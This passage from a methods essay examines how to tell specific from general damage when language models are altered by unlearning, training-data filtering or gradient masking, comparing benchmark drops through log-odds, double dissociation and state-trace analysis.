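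Many of the effects in Benchmark Profiling are small enough for sampling error to matter. On the standard CommonsenseQA validation set of 1,221 questions, the commonsense ablation lowered the number of correct answers by about 18, and the average ablation lowered it by about 30. If an ablation switches a tenth of the answers between right and wrong, the standard error of the drop is about 11 answers, so the gap of 12 is weak evidence that commonsense matters less than the other abilities.

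The same caution applies to Kim and colleagues' claim that ablating an irrelevant ability can improve a score. They report gains of 1 to 2 points on LogiQA in their text, but the most negative AIS in the LogiQA column, −0.0098, corresponds to at most 0.7 points on a four-option test. On WinoGrande, a two-option test of pronouns, the gains are below 0.1 points.

More questions reduce only the error that comes from the choice of questions. Unlearning also depends on the random order of the training texts, so a second run could damage the model differently. If the estimate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points and the questions contribute a standard error of 2, the total standard error is 3.6 points for one run and 2.2 for the average of nine. More runs than that help little unless the team also adds questions.

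The variation between runs may be small in some settings. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on two image tasks, using five seeds for each, and added the task vectors in all 25 pairs across the two tasks. Accuracy hardly varied between pairs. But they warned that language models might vary more, and adding two vectors is a gentler change than unlearning. The biology team should therefore repeat the biology and history unlearning with several seeds, calculate the difference-in-differences for each pair of runs, and report how much it varies.

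## Replacing the leaky intervention with a cleaner one

The curvature edit and BalancedSubnet damaged OLMo-2 in different ways, and more analysis of the same scores couldn't settle how much of the fall in object counting was specific. Every correction so far assumes something about how the model would have scored with the general damage but the construct intact. Nobody has such a model, and scores from the damaged copy can't show whether the assumption holds.

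The alternative is to use an intervention that does less general damage. With 3 units of damage, the specific effect could be anywhere from 0 to 9 points because the team didn't know the biology exam's vulnerability. With 0.2 units and a vulnerability of at most 4, the damage accounts for less than 1 point, so the team hardly needs to know the vulnerability.

Two cleaner methods act during the model's original training instead of after it. One keeps biology out of the training data, and the other confines what the model learns about biology to weights that the team can later delete.

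### Leaving the subject out of the training data

In data filtering, a team trains one model on a full collection of texts and another on the same collection with the biology texts removed. The second model never learned biology, so the team doesn't have to damage it to remove that knowledge.

In the largest test here, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list linked to dangerous biology, about 8% of the main training set. The filtered models fell to chance on a version of the WMDP biology test that hides the answer options and compares the probability the model assigns to each answer. They showed no apparent loss on the non-biology parts of MMLU or on three tests of reading and common sense.

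The filtered models also did well on 1,000 biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so trouble reading biology texts or answering in the required format is unlikely to explain their poor scores without the passage. Models altered by Circuit Breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal activity on unwanted texts, did badly even with the passage. Circuit Breaking therefore damages more than stored knowledge. But it lowered scores on the multiple-choice version of WMDP further than filtering did, so a team that judged the interventions only by the size of the drop would have preferred it.

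In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical content from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Filtering single tokens instead of whole documents preserved more biology knowledge for the same loss of medical knowledge. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, slightly worse than the unfiltered model on biology, and no worse on other sciences or the humanities. This is close to the pattern a specific effect should produce across benchmark families.

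Similar evidence comes from models trained on protein sequences instead of text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) compares models trained with and without viral data. After both had the same further training, the correlation between predictions and laboratory results for viral proteins was 0.063 higher in the model trained with viral data. For other proteins it was only 0.010 higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

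### Selective Gradient Masking

Filtering depends on finding all the biology, which is difficult when an article on farming or medicine may include a few paragraphs of it. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) to cope with such gaps. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens:

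1. In each layer block, they reserved 1 of the 32 attention heads (parallel parts of the attention layer) and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units for biology.
2. When the model read a biology article, it used all its weights to make predictions, but training updated only the reserved ones.
3. For a random 10% of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them.
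4. They trained on the remaining 90% of the other articles in the ordinary way.
5. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

Unlabelled biology can still reach the other weights in step 4, but most of what the model learns from it seems to go to the reserved weights, which already handle the subject. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled, a fifth of the Spanish text, and the finished model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens.

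On Wikipedia, Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. At any given loss on general text, SGTM left the model worse at predicting biology than either filter did. They also converted the final losses into compute penalties, where a penalty of 95% means that an unfiltered model could have reached the same loss with 95% less computation.

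| Method | Biology | Neighbouring subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

SGTM removed slightly more biology than the strict filter and did much less harm to neighbouring subjects, with a small loss of general knowledge. It still harmed those subjects more than the weak filter did, so neither SGTM nor the weak filter is cleaner in every respect.

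The negative penalties can make benchmark studies underestimate a specific effect. Shilov and colleagues trained all the models for the same number of steps, so the filtered models were trained on more general text in place of the biology and became better at it. Their general damage in the drop equation is therefore negative. If it is −1 and the exam has a vulnerability of 3, a specific effect of 6 points will show up as a drop of only 3.

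SGTM also lets a team compare the same model before and after the deletion, so the training history is identical. This comparison is of little use with the standard settings, because the model learns biology badly even before the deletion, with a compute penalty of 85%. A looser version, which lets biology articles update some shared weights, had a penalty of 30% before the deletion and 88% after. This version seems better suited to testing an exam, even though it removes biology less completely.

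However, nobody could run that test on these models. Shilov and colleagues measured only the loss on text, because models of this size are too weak to give meaningful results on tests like WMDP. Rathi and Radford had the same problem and used multiple-choice tests only for their 1.8-billion-parameter models.

### Unlearning from less entangled models

Masking can also show whether ordinary unlearning does less damage when subjects are more separate within a model. Wang and colleagues found more damage in image generators when the target overlapped with its neighbours, but they compared different targets, which may differ in other ways. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) varied the model while keeping the target, data and unlearning methods fixed.

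They trained six 254-million-parameter models on Wikipedia, using SGTM in the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the training steps. They kept the reserved weights because they wanted masking to separate biology from the other subjects, not remove it. To check this, they compared the models' internal activity on 1,024 articles from each domain. By all three measures, biology moved further from the other subjects as the share of masked steps grew, with the largest change between 40 and 60%.

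Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods to every model:

- Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) makes biology text harder to predict while training the model to keep predicting other text well.
- Weight divergence regularization (WDR) trains only on the other text while pushing the weights away from their original values.
- RMU is the same scrambling method as in the earlier comparisons.

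They tried four to six settings per method with five random seeds each, and traced the retain-forget curve for every model. Because the six models started with different losses, they measured each change from the model's own starting point. The retain cost is the rise in loss on subjects unrelated to biology. They compared it at the point where biology loss had risen by 0.4:

| Method | Retain cost of the ordinary model, relative to the most disentangled models |
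|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times |
| WDR | About 1.3 times, with overlapping error bars |
| RMU | About 4 times |

The WGA result is the clearest, because the ordinary model had the most collateral damage at every level of forgetting. For RMU, the model with 20% masked steps did not fit the order and did about as well as the most disentangled models. On medicine, chemistry and other neighbouring subjects, which none of the methods tried to protect, the order held for WGA and weakly for WDR, but there was no clear order for RMU.

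Retain costs depended far more on the choice of method than on entanglement. They were about a hundred times smaller under RMU than under WDR, but differed by a factor of at most 4 between models. A team working with an existing model might therefore gain more from switching methods than from training a disentangled model. But loss on Wikipedia text may not reflect all the damage that RMU does, just as MMLU scores did not in Zhu and colleagues' cybersecurity experiment.

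### When further forgetting counts as damage

Wybitul and colleagues stopped each unlearning run once its biology loss exceeded that of a model trained without the biology articles by more than a small buffer. A model that has never read a biology article can still predict much of one, since it knows English and some general science. If an unlearned copy does worse than that, it has probably lost something other than biology. They therefore treated any further rise in loss as damage.

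The same reasoning sets an upper limit on the specific effect in an exam. Suppose the original model scored 70% on the biology exam and a model trained without biology scored 64%. Losing everything the biology texts taught would then lower the score by only 6 points, so at least half of the unlearned copy's 12-point drop would have another cause. The team could conclude this without knowing the exam's vulnerability.

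The ceiling doesn't identify the cause of a smaller drop. A copy that scores 65% could have lost most of its biology knowledge, or kept nearly all of it and suffered general damage. The ceiling will also be too low if the filtered model gained general skill from the extra text, or if some biology text got past the filter.

### Objections to the cleaner methods

A model can learn part of a subject without being trained on it directly. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models on full games but removed replies to check from the training objective. Those replies stayed in the input, but the models were never trained to predict them. One such model put 48% of its probability on moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for an ordinary model. But the legal reply it ranked highest matched the move played in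 64% of positions, against 68% for the ordinary model and 30% by chance. The model had learned which replies were good from the rest of the game, even though it had barely learned the rule about check.

A model trained without biology may pick up some of the subject from chemistry, medicine and general reasoning. Its score on an exam that needs this kind of knowledge will then fall less than the exam's dependence on biology would suggest. The team can't assume that the filtered model knows no biology, but a manipulation check can show how much it still knows.

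Even a small gap in the filter can matter. Marosi and Antal found that, for models with the same loss on everything else, the odds of a legal reply to check followed a simple mixture:

odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

Here f is the share of the relevant training examples that the model keeps. Suppose a fully trained model answers 90% of questions correctly (odds of 9) and an untrained one answers 33% correctly (odds of 0.5). Keeping a tenth of the examples gives odds of 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.35, or 57% correct, so filtering out 90% of the examples removes only 58% of the accuracy gained from training. The formula was accurate for this chess skill, but it fitted several skills in other domains poorly without adjustment, so it is only a rough guide for biology.

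Filtered models also differ in what else they learned. O'Brien and colleagues repeated some of the remaining text to match the token count, and in one version they replaced the removed documents with acceptable scientific ones. Neither change makes the two models' training data identical apart from biology. A control intervention helps more. Marosi and Antal removed an equal density of random examples, and this did not delay the chess skill. Matching the models on general loss also helps. In one test, Shilov and colleagues used the filtered models from steps 8,000 and 8,500 of 9,689, when their general loss was close to the SGTM model's. So even a clean intervention benefits from the designs it was meant to replace, although they have much less to correct.

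Filtering also complicates the comparison because a filtered model comes from a separate training run, whereas an unlearned model starts as a copy of the original. Even two models trained separately on identical data would disagree on some questions, so the team would need several runs with filtering and several without to measure this variation.

That makes the required compute a serious concern. Wybitul and colleagues needed 9,689 steps to train each model, but at most 100 to unlearn biology. A grid of ten subjects would require ten full training runs, before any repeats. The results so far also come from models much smaller than the leading ones, with 254 million parameters for SGTM and at most 7 billion for filtering. O'Brien and colleagues have released their models, partly to let others study the effects of the removed data, and a team can test a new benchmark on them without training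 anything. But the filtered models lack only one narrow subject, and the unfiltered version scores just 50% on WMDP biology, where always choosing the longest answer scores 46%.

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone, because masking alters the training procedure and may change other properties of the model. They had expected the distance between neighbouring subjects and the rest to stay about the same, since SGTM treats both as non-biology, but it grew by a quarter to a third as much as the distance between biology and the rest did. They suspect that neighbouring articles contain unlabelled biology, which masking moves along with the labelled part. This explanation is plausible and fits the Spanish results, but it means that the control did not stay fixed.

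Differences in the starting loss are perhaps a bigger problem. Under full masking, Shilov and colleagues' model learned biology about as well as an ordinary model would with 15% of the compute. If the heavily masked models here also knew less biology, a rise of 0.4 in their loss probably means they forgot less than the ordinary model did, because the same drop in loss takes less compute early in training than later. Some of the fourfold advantage could then come from having less to remove. Comparing the models at an equal final biology loss, or in units of compute, would test this. The direction of the result still seems likely to be right because it agrees with the image-model results, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

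### Agreement among several leaky interventions

A team that can't afford a clean intervention can use several leaky ones and see whether they agree. Suppose unlearning, weight ablation and fine-tuning on wrong answers each give an estimate of the specific effect, and each estimate contains an error from side effects. If the errors have a standard deviation σ and a correlation ρ between methods, the standard deviation of the average of m estimates is:

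σ × √((1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m)

If each method's error has a standard deviation of 4 points and the errors are uncorrelated, averaging three methods reduces the standard deviation to 2.3 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it falls only to 3.7, and adding more methods cannot bring it below about 3.6. Agreement between methods is therefore informative to the extent that their errors have different causes.

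The formula also assumes that errors average zero, but general damage nearly always lowers scores, so three damaging methods could agree on a large effect that doesn't exist. It is better to include a method that errs in the opposite direction. A filtered model with extra general training tends to understate the specific effect, while an unlearned copy tends to overstate it. If the exam score drops by 5 points in the filtered model and 12 in the unlearned copy, and a manipulation check shows that both lack about the same amount of biology knowledge, the specific effect is probably between 5 and 12 points.

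Filtering and Circuit Breaking also make a useful pair, because only Circuit Breaking stopped the models from using a biology passage in the prompt. If both lower an exam score, trouble reading biology text can't explain the whole result. Two unlearning methods trained on the same 5,000 biology texts are a much weaker pair, because both may damage scientific vocabulary or teach the model to refuse biology questions, and a drop in the score from either cause would look like confirmation.

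The entanglement experiment shows how a shared side effect can weaken the evidence from agreement between methods. WGA, WDR and RMU work differently, so a quirk of one unlearning method is unlikely to explain why all three did less damage in disentangled models. But all three started from the same six models, so if masking changed something else that makes unlearning easier, it would affect all three results, and adding a fourth method wouldn't help. Wybitul and colleagues also cite earlier studies that left the model alone and varied the data or the unlearning method. Those studies have other confounds, but masking isn't one of them, so their agreement adds more evidence than a fourth method would.

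### Testing control designs on known facts

Researchers could check these designs directly if they had a case with a known specific effect. *LACUNA*, the testbed with known storage locations, nearly provides one. Boglioni and colleagues taught models with 1 and 7 billion parameters the personal details of 1,200 invented people, split into six groups. Training on a group's details could update only that group's randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights, while training on ordinary text could update all of them.

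They then measured localization precision, the probability that an unlearning method's changes give a weight storing the unwanted facts a higher score than a weight outside that set. A value of 0.5 is chance level. On email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO scored 0.515. An "oracle" method, which was given the right weights and could change only those, scored 0.915.

SimNPO still made the model forget selectively. After unlearning, the model reproduced 17.7% of the tokens in the unwanted answers and 100% of those in the answers it was meant to keep. The oracle did better, with 1.6% and 100%. A method can change mostly irrelevant weights and still remove most of the target from the model's answers, so localization precision is a poor substitute for a manipulation check.

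Boglioni and colleagues credit the oracle's success to precise targeting, but the oracle also used a different training objective from SimNPO. Lee and colleagues, who kept the objective the same and changed only the location, found no reliable benefit from knowing the right weights. Running the oracle's objective on the same number of randomly chosen weights would show whether the targeting or the objective explains its success.

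The invented facts are probably more useful than the known locations for validating control designs. No other text teaches these facts and no ordinary exam requires them, so a researcher can be sure that removing them has no specific effect on a history test. She could also write a test with 40 questions about the invented people and 60 on general knowledge, so that she would know in advance the true effect of losing the facts. She could then unlearn the facts with a leaky method and see which correction comes closest to that value. The other five groups would provide off-target controls of the same size and kind.

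A design that fails this test is unlikely to work on a real exam. Passing would be weaker evidence, because a model can work out much of biology from the rest of what it knows, but not an invented phone number. The invented facts are also much easier to separate from other knowledge than a real subject is, so the test omits the entanglement that makes unlearning biology leak.

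## Whether drops on different benchmarks share a scale

Teams usually compare the drop on one benchmark with the drop on another, whatever the intervention. Subtracting one drop from the other treats a point on each benchmark as equal, and there is often no good reason to believe that.

Suppose a target benchmark falls from 90% to 80% and a control benchmark from 60% to 47%. The control has lost more, 13 points against 10, so a simple difference-in-differences shows no specific effect. But the error rate on the target has doubled, while the error rate on the control has risen by only a third. Log-odds, defined as ln(p / (1 − p)) for a score p, take account of both correct answers and errors:

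Target: ln(0.90/0.10) − ln(0.80/0.20) = 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81

Control: ln(0.60/0.40) − ln(0.47/0.53) = 0.41 + 0.12 = 0.53

On the log-odds scale the target has lost more, which reverses the conclusion. Adding questions makes both estimates more precise but doesn't resolve the disagreement. With 5,000 questions per benchmark and separate samples for each score, the standard error is about 1.2 points for the 3-point gap and about 0.07 for the gap of almost 0.3 in log-odds, so a team could report either result as statistically significant.

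### Floors, ceilings and unequal difficulty

A benchmark score counts right and wrong answers but doesn't measure how close the model came to answering differently. Damage lowers the score only when it changes an answer from right to wrong. A model that scores 98% probably answers most questions with some margin, so moderate damage barely lowers its score (a ceiling effect). Once a model is guessing on a four-option test, its score will stay near 25% even with further damage.

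Between these limits, the same damage can cost very different numbers of points. If log-odds were the right scale, a loss of 0.81 would have these effects on open-ended benchmarks, where guessing doesn't help:

| Score before (%) | Score after (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 95.6 | 2.4 |
| 90 | 80 | 10 |
| 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 30 | 16 | 14 |

Two benchmarks with the same starting score can also fall by different amounts. Suppose the model answers every question on one benchmark correctly 60% of the time. The other mixes easy questions (95%) and hard ones (25%) in equal numbers, so it also averages 60%. If the log-odds of a correct answer drop by 0.81 on every question, the uniform benchmark falls by 20 points and the mixed one by about 9, because the mixed benchmark's questions start further from 50%, where a change in log-odds affects accuracy most.

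### Interactions that a change of scale removes

Psychologists met this problem in memory research. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, considered a hypothetical experiment that tests people's memory after 5 and 20 seconds, under two conditions. The share of correct responses falls further in one condition, but this doesn't show that people forget faster there, because nobody knows the curve that relates the share of correct responses to the quality of the stored information. Loftus drew four possible rising curves. With two of them, people still forgot faster in that condition, with one they forgot equally fast in both, and with one they forgot faster in the other condition.

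Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call an interaction removable if some order-preserving change of scale can eliminate it. They illustrate the role of scale with a 100 km journey, where speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes but speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14, so equal changes in speed produce unequal changes in time. Among 66 significant interactions in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging*, they found only four that were clearly not removable. When they gave 100 people, mostly psychology students and academics, a made-up study with a removable interaction, four recognised the problem.

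Partial knowledge of the curve can help. Loftus shows that if the curve flattens towards higher scores, a larger drop from a higher starting score must also be a larger loss of the underlying quantity. In the example above, the drop from the higher score is the smaller one, so knowing that the curve flattens would not show which loss is larger.

Comparing two benchmarks is harder than comparing two memory conditions, because Loftus assumed one curve for all his data, while a biology exam and a law exam may each have their own. If they do, a team can't trust even a comparison in which the law score rises and the biology score falls below it, since which score is higher depends on how each exam converts ability into points. Comparing two altered copies of a model on the same exam avoids this problem.

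### When equal drops stay equal on every scale

Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, worked out when parallel trends, the economists' version of equal drops, hold on every scale that preserves order. Translated to benchmarks, let F be the distribution across questions of some graded outcome, such as the probability the model gives to the correct answer. For benchmark *j* at time *t*, before or after general damage, the condition is:

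F_jt(y) = θ × G_t(y) + (1 − θ) × H_j(y)

In the simplest reading, a share θ of the questions on each benchmark behaves as if it came from one common pool (G), and damage doesn't affect the rest (H). If θ = 1, all the questions behave as if they had been divided between the two benchmarks at random, and if θ = 0, damage changes neither distribution. Few pairs of real exams are likely to meet this condition even approximately. In their survey *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), Roth, Sant'Anna and two colleagues also expect parallel trends to depend on the choice of scale in most economic applications.

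The theorem rescales each question's outcome before averaging. If outcomes are only right or wrong, this just replaces the marks 0 and 1 with two other numbers, so the theorem has no useful consequence. It also doesn't cover the log-odds of an average score, which rescale the score after averaging. But a little algebra shows that two equal drops in average score stay equal on every scale applied to both benchmarks only if the benchmarks have the same starting score and the same final score, or if neither score changes.

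Roth and Sant'Anna also offer a check that a team with graded outcomes could adapt. For each range of probabilities, the team takes the share of target benchmark questions that originally fell in that range and adds the change in the control benchmark's share after the intervention. A share can't be below zero, so if the result is clearly negative for some range, the assumption of equal drops can't hold on every scale. In an analysis of American minimum wages, this check rejected independence from scale for 2007 to 2015 (p < 0.001) but not for 2010 to 2015 (p = 0.29). The second result doesn't establish independence, since the check can easily miss a violation.

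### Choosing a common scale

Researchers can convert both drops to another scale before comparing them, as the next table shows for the example. The last row assumes that each answer is one token long and that the model's probability for the correct answer equals the benchmark score on every question.

| Scale | Target loss | Control loss | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10 | 13 | Control |
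| Points corrected for guessing, four options | 13.3 | 17.3 | Control |
| Log-odds | 0.81 | 0.53 | Target |
| Log-odds corrected for guessing, four options | 0.86 | 0.75 | Target |
| Log-odds corrected for guessing, three options | 0.89 | 0.95 | Control |
| Loss on the correct answer | 0.12 | 0.24 | Control |

Chance correction, which S-Unlearning applies to general accuracy, assumes that a model either can identify the right answer or picks at random from all the options. A model that can rule out two of the four options violates this assumption. The correction gives both benchmarks the same floor but doesn't adjust for differences in their ceilings or difficulty.

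Log-odds stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, which partly offsets floor and ceiling effects. Comparing drops in log-odds requires equal damage to subtract an equal amount from the log-odds of every benchmark's average score. As the mixed benchmark showed, this fails when benchmarks differ in their spread of difficulty, even if it holds exactly for each question. Log-odds are also unstable near 0% and 100%. On a 500-question test, a fall from 499 correct answers to 498 lowers the log-odds by about 0.7, nearly as much as a fall from 90% to 80%. Wagenmakers and colleagues warn that an orderly pattern in log-odds doesn't make log-odds the right scale, because another plausible scale may give a different pattern.

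Per-token loss, the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens of the correct answer, detects damage too small to change an answer and keeps rising with further damage once the answer is wrong. Using it to compare benchmarks assumes that an equal rise in loss means equal damage on any text. But a text full of stock phrases has many tokens that the model will predict well even after heavy damage, which keeps the average loss down. The loss also measures how well the model predicts one particular wording, though several wordings would usually be marked correct on an exam.

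The team can instead match the control questions to the target questions on difficulty before the intervention. Wagenmakers and colleagues describe a similar procedure for memory studies, in which each person studies a list just long enough to recall half of it an hour later. Researchers then compare forgetting from that starting point. If two benchmarks have the same starting score, the one with the larger drop also has the larger loss on any common scale. Matching still assumes that the two sets of questions share a curve, which is more plausible if they also have the same spread of difficulty and are difficult for similar reasons.

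A team can get matching badly wrong if it selects questions that the model answered correctly by luck. Suppose the model scores 60% on a pool of four-option questions because it knows 46.7% of the answers and guesses the rest, so about 22% of its correct answers are lucky guesses. If the team builds a control test with a starting score of 90%, mostly from questions the model answered correctly, a change that only reshuffles the guesses will lower the score to 77.5%. To avoid this, the team can select questions with one ordering of the answer options and measure the starting score with another.

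Matching seems the most useful of these remedies because it removes the unequal starting points that make results differ between scales. Wagenmakers and colleagues also suggest trying several plausible scales. If points, log-odds and loss all lead to the same conclusion, the choice between them matters much less, although they could still share an error.

### Double dissociation

In a double dissociation, intervention A lowers scores on the first benchmark more than intervention B does, while B lowers scores on the second benchmark more than A does. This pattern holds under any rescaling of either benchmark.

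The idea comes from research on brain injury. Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, trace the principle to the French physician Bouillaud in 1825, but the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber gave the first clear working definition in 1955. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, quotes Teuber's suggestion that a brain lesion might have two effects, "a specific one, depending on locus, and a general one, perhaps depending on size". The equation for the drop also separates a specific effect from a general one.

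Teuber discussed injuries to the temporal lobes that impair visual discrimination but spare discrimination by touch. He pointed out that visual discrimination might simply be more vulnerable to such injuries. Earlier experiments on rats had shown how this could happen. Destroying more than 15% of the cortex seriously disrupted a rat's ability to run a complex maze, while destroying as much as 50% left its performance in a simpler maze unaffected. This difference can arise without a separate system for complex mazes.

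The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, in a 1988 book that Davies discusses, called such a result a resource artefact. His example was a patient who could read common words but not rare ones. Chater and Ganis (1991) give the example that many people can walk normally but hardly run, because running demands more of the same legs and lungs. Similarly, if unlearning biology lowers the biology exam score but not the law exam score, the reason may only be that the biology exam is harder.

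Teuber proposed looking for a second injury with the reverse pattern. In a well-known pair of memory cases, the patient HM could repeat a short list of digits but couldn't form new long-term memories. On its own, this fitted the theory of the time that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. The patient KF had poor recall of digits but normal long-term learning, which counted heavily against that theory.

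The definition has to require more than a comparison of two tasks within each patient. Bates and colleagues illustrate the problem with two hypothetical patients who differ only in how much of one mental resource they have lost. The invented scores below apply the same idea to two copies of a model. In this example, law scores hold up under light damage and then collapse as damage increases, while biology scores fall steadily. Each figure is a percentage of the original score.

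| Copy | Biology exam | Law exam |
|---|---|---|
| Light damage | 75 | 95 |
| Heavy damage | 30 | 10 |

The lightly damaged copy does worse in biology than in law, and the heavily damaged copy does the reverse. The heavily damaged copy is worse on both exams, so the amount of damage explains the whole pattern, even though it resembles a double dissociation. Davies, following Shallice, therefore requires comparing patients with each other on the same task.

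To prove that this version rules out a single quantity of damage, suppose the biology score B(g) and the law score L(g) depend only on general damage g, and neither ever rises as g rises.

1. Suppose the first intervention leaves a lower biology score than the second, so B(g₁) < B(g₂).
2. Since B never rises with damage, the first intervention must have done more damage, so g₁ > g₂.
3. Since L never rises with damage either, L(g₁) ≤ L(g₂).

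If the intervention that hurts biology more hurts law less, the two interventions must therefore differ in something besides the amount of damage. The proof depends only on the order of scores on each exam, so it doesn't matter whether the exams are equally difficult or whether the team reports points or log-odds.

The edits that Merullo and colleagues made to OLMo-2 pass this test. The curvature edit hurt multistep arithmetic far more than BalancedSubnet did, and BalancedSubnet hurt word sorting far more than the curvature edit did. Each task has 250 questions, and the gaps are 39 and 33 questions, so chance is an unlikely explanation. No choice of scale can make these results fit a single quantity of damage. But the word-sorting loss was probably a side effect of BalancedSubnet, so the crossing could come from two kinds of general damage and needn't involve two intended abilities. Double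 dissociations can also occur in networks without separate modules.

The proof also depends on the direction of the effect. If damage lowers one score and raises the other, a single quantity can produce a crossing. This seems possible in some cases, since OLMo-2's score on Boolean expressions rose after the curvature edit. According to Kadlec and van Rooij's *Beyond Existence*, one crossing is enough to reject a single-process explanation if both scores move in the same direction with the underlying quantity. If each score moves in a consistent direction but the two directions may differ, the researcher needs a stronger pattern called reversed association.

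### State-trace analysis

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, introduced reversed association to replace ordinary dissociations, which they considered unreliable evidence of separate processes. Reversed association requires two comparisons between interventions, one in which both scores move the same way and another in which one score rises while the other falls. Together, these show that no steadily rising or steadily falling curve can describe how the scores relate.

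State-trace analysis, which *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments* credits to Bamber, extends this to many conditions. In a benchmark study, each altered copy is plotted as one point, with its law score on the horizontal axis and its biology score on the vertical axis. If both scores depend on one quantity of damage, all the points should lie on a single rising curve, apart from sampling error. The curve can have any rising shape, so the team doesn't need to choose a scale.

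*Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind* notes that many dissociations that were once taken as evidence of several mental processes disappear under state-trace analysis, because they relied on a straight-line relation between process and score. But a single curve doesn't prove that only one process is at work. *Multiple latent variables but functionally dependent output mappings* explains that several hidden variables can produce one curve if they always change together. For example, an unlearning method that always damages reading and arithmetic in the same proportion would produce a single curve.

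Varying the dose makes the analysis more sensitive. In the earlier example, biology unlearning lowered the biology exam score by 12 points and the law exam score by 3, while history unlearning lowered them by 6 and 2. Biology unlearning did more harm on both exams, so the scores don't cross, even though 3 of the 12 points are a specific effect. If the team strengthens the history unlearning to 3.75 units of damage, it lowers the biology score by 11.25 points and the law score by 3.75. The scores then cross, but by only 0.75 points on each exam. If a tenth of the answers differ between the two copies, the team would need about 7,000 questions per exam for each gap to reach two standard errors.

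Unlearning law instead of history would produce a much larger crossing. Suppose law unlearning does 3 units of general damage and has a specific effect of 6 points on the law exam, so that it lowers the biology and law scores by 9 points each. Biology unlearning then lowers the biology score by 3 points more than law unlearning does, and law unlearning lowers the law score by 6 points more than biology unlearning does. A practical test therefore needs at least two targeted interventions, each with a strong effect on its own exam.

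Matching the copies on the control benchmark produces a borderline case, where the lines touch without crossing. In the largest CLIP model, the negated task vectors and the random vectors left ImageNet accuracy equal but target accuracy about 42 points apart. If ImageNet accuracy always falls as damage rises, a single quantity of damage can't explain both results, whatever the scale. Wagenmakers and colleagues treat this pattern cautiously, because a non-significant difference doesn't prove that two scores are equal. Equal control scores are especially weak evidence when they are near the benchmark's floor or ceiling. That caution seems to matter little for CLIP, because the target gap is so wide and the control benchmark is large, with scores well away from both limits.

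### One-sided effects and false crossings

An intervention can have a specific effect without producing a double dissociation. If biology unlearning does far more general damage than law unlearning, it may lower scores on both exams more. The lack of a double dissociation is therefore weak evidence against a specific effect, especially if the team tested each intervention at only one strength.

Chance can also create a crossing. If two interventions do equal general damage and have no specific effects, which copy scores lower on each exam depends only on sampling error. With independent errors, the predicted crossing appears one time in four. The team should therefore require each of the two differences to be significant in the predicted direction. Testing each at the 5% level keeps the risk of a false crossing to at most 5%. This follows from the proof above, which shows that if damage is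 a single quantity, at least one of the true differences is zero or in the wrong direction.

That protection applies to a pair chosen in advance. The Benchmark Profiling matrix has ten interventions and ten benchmarks, which give 2,025 combinations of two interventions and two benchmarks, so searching all of them would probably turn up some convincing false crossings.

Variation between training runs adds to the risk, and a few runs give only a rough estimate of that variation. Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray's *Wanted* (2003) addresses the same problem in comparisons of single patients with small control groups, and argues against treating a small group's average and standard deviation as exact. With five control runs, a target run has to lie about 2.3 standard deviations from their average to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. Treating the estimates as exact would lower that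 threshold to 1.6.

### Measuring the joint curve of two benchmarks

The dispute over scale is partly empirical. A team can measure how scores on two benchmarks fall together by damaging copies of the model in many ways unrelated to either subject. For biology and law, it could add random changes of several sizes to the weights, remove weights at random, and unlearn subjects such as cookery and medieval history to several degrees. Plotting each copy's biology score against its law score then gives the pair's joint curve under general damage.

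With the curve, the team in the opening example could separate general damage from a specific effect without a common scale. The control benchmark fell to 47%, so they would look up the target score that usually goes with that control score. If it is 87%, general damage explains 3 of the 10 points lost on the target and the other 7 are specific. If it is 80%, there is no sign of a specific effect. The vulnerability adjustment in the difference-in-differences is a simple version of this method that assumes the drops on the two benchmarks keep a fixed ratio.

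The scatter around the curve matters as much as its shape. If the copies typically fall 2 points from the curve, a gap of 7 is hard to attribute to general damage. If they typically fall 8 points from it, the two benchmarks are a poor pair, and no formula will make their drops comparable. If random changes and off-target unlearning produce different curves, the team should use the one from off-target unlearning, because biology unlearning probably does similar damage.

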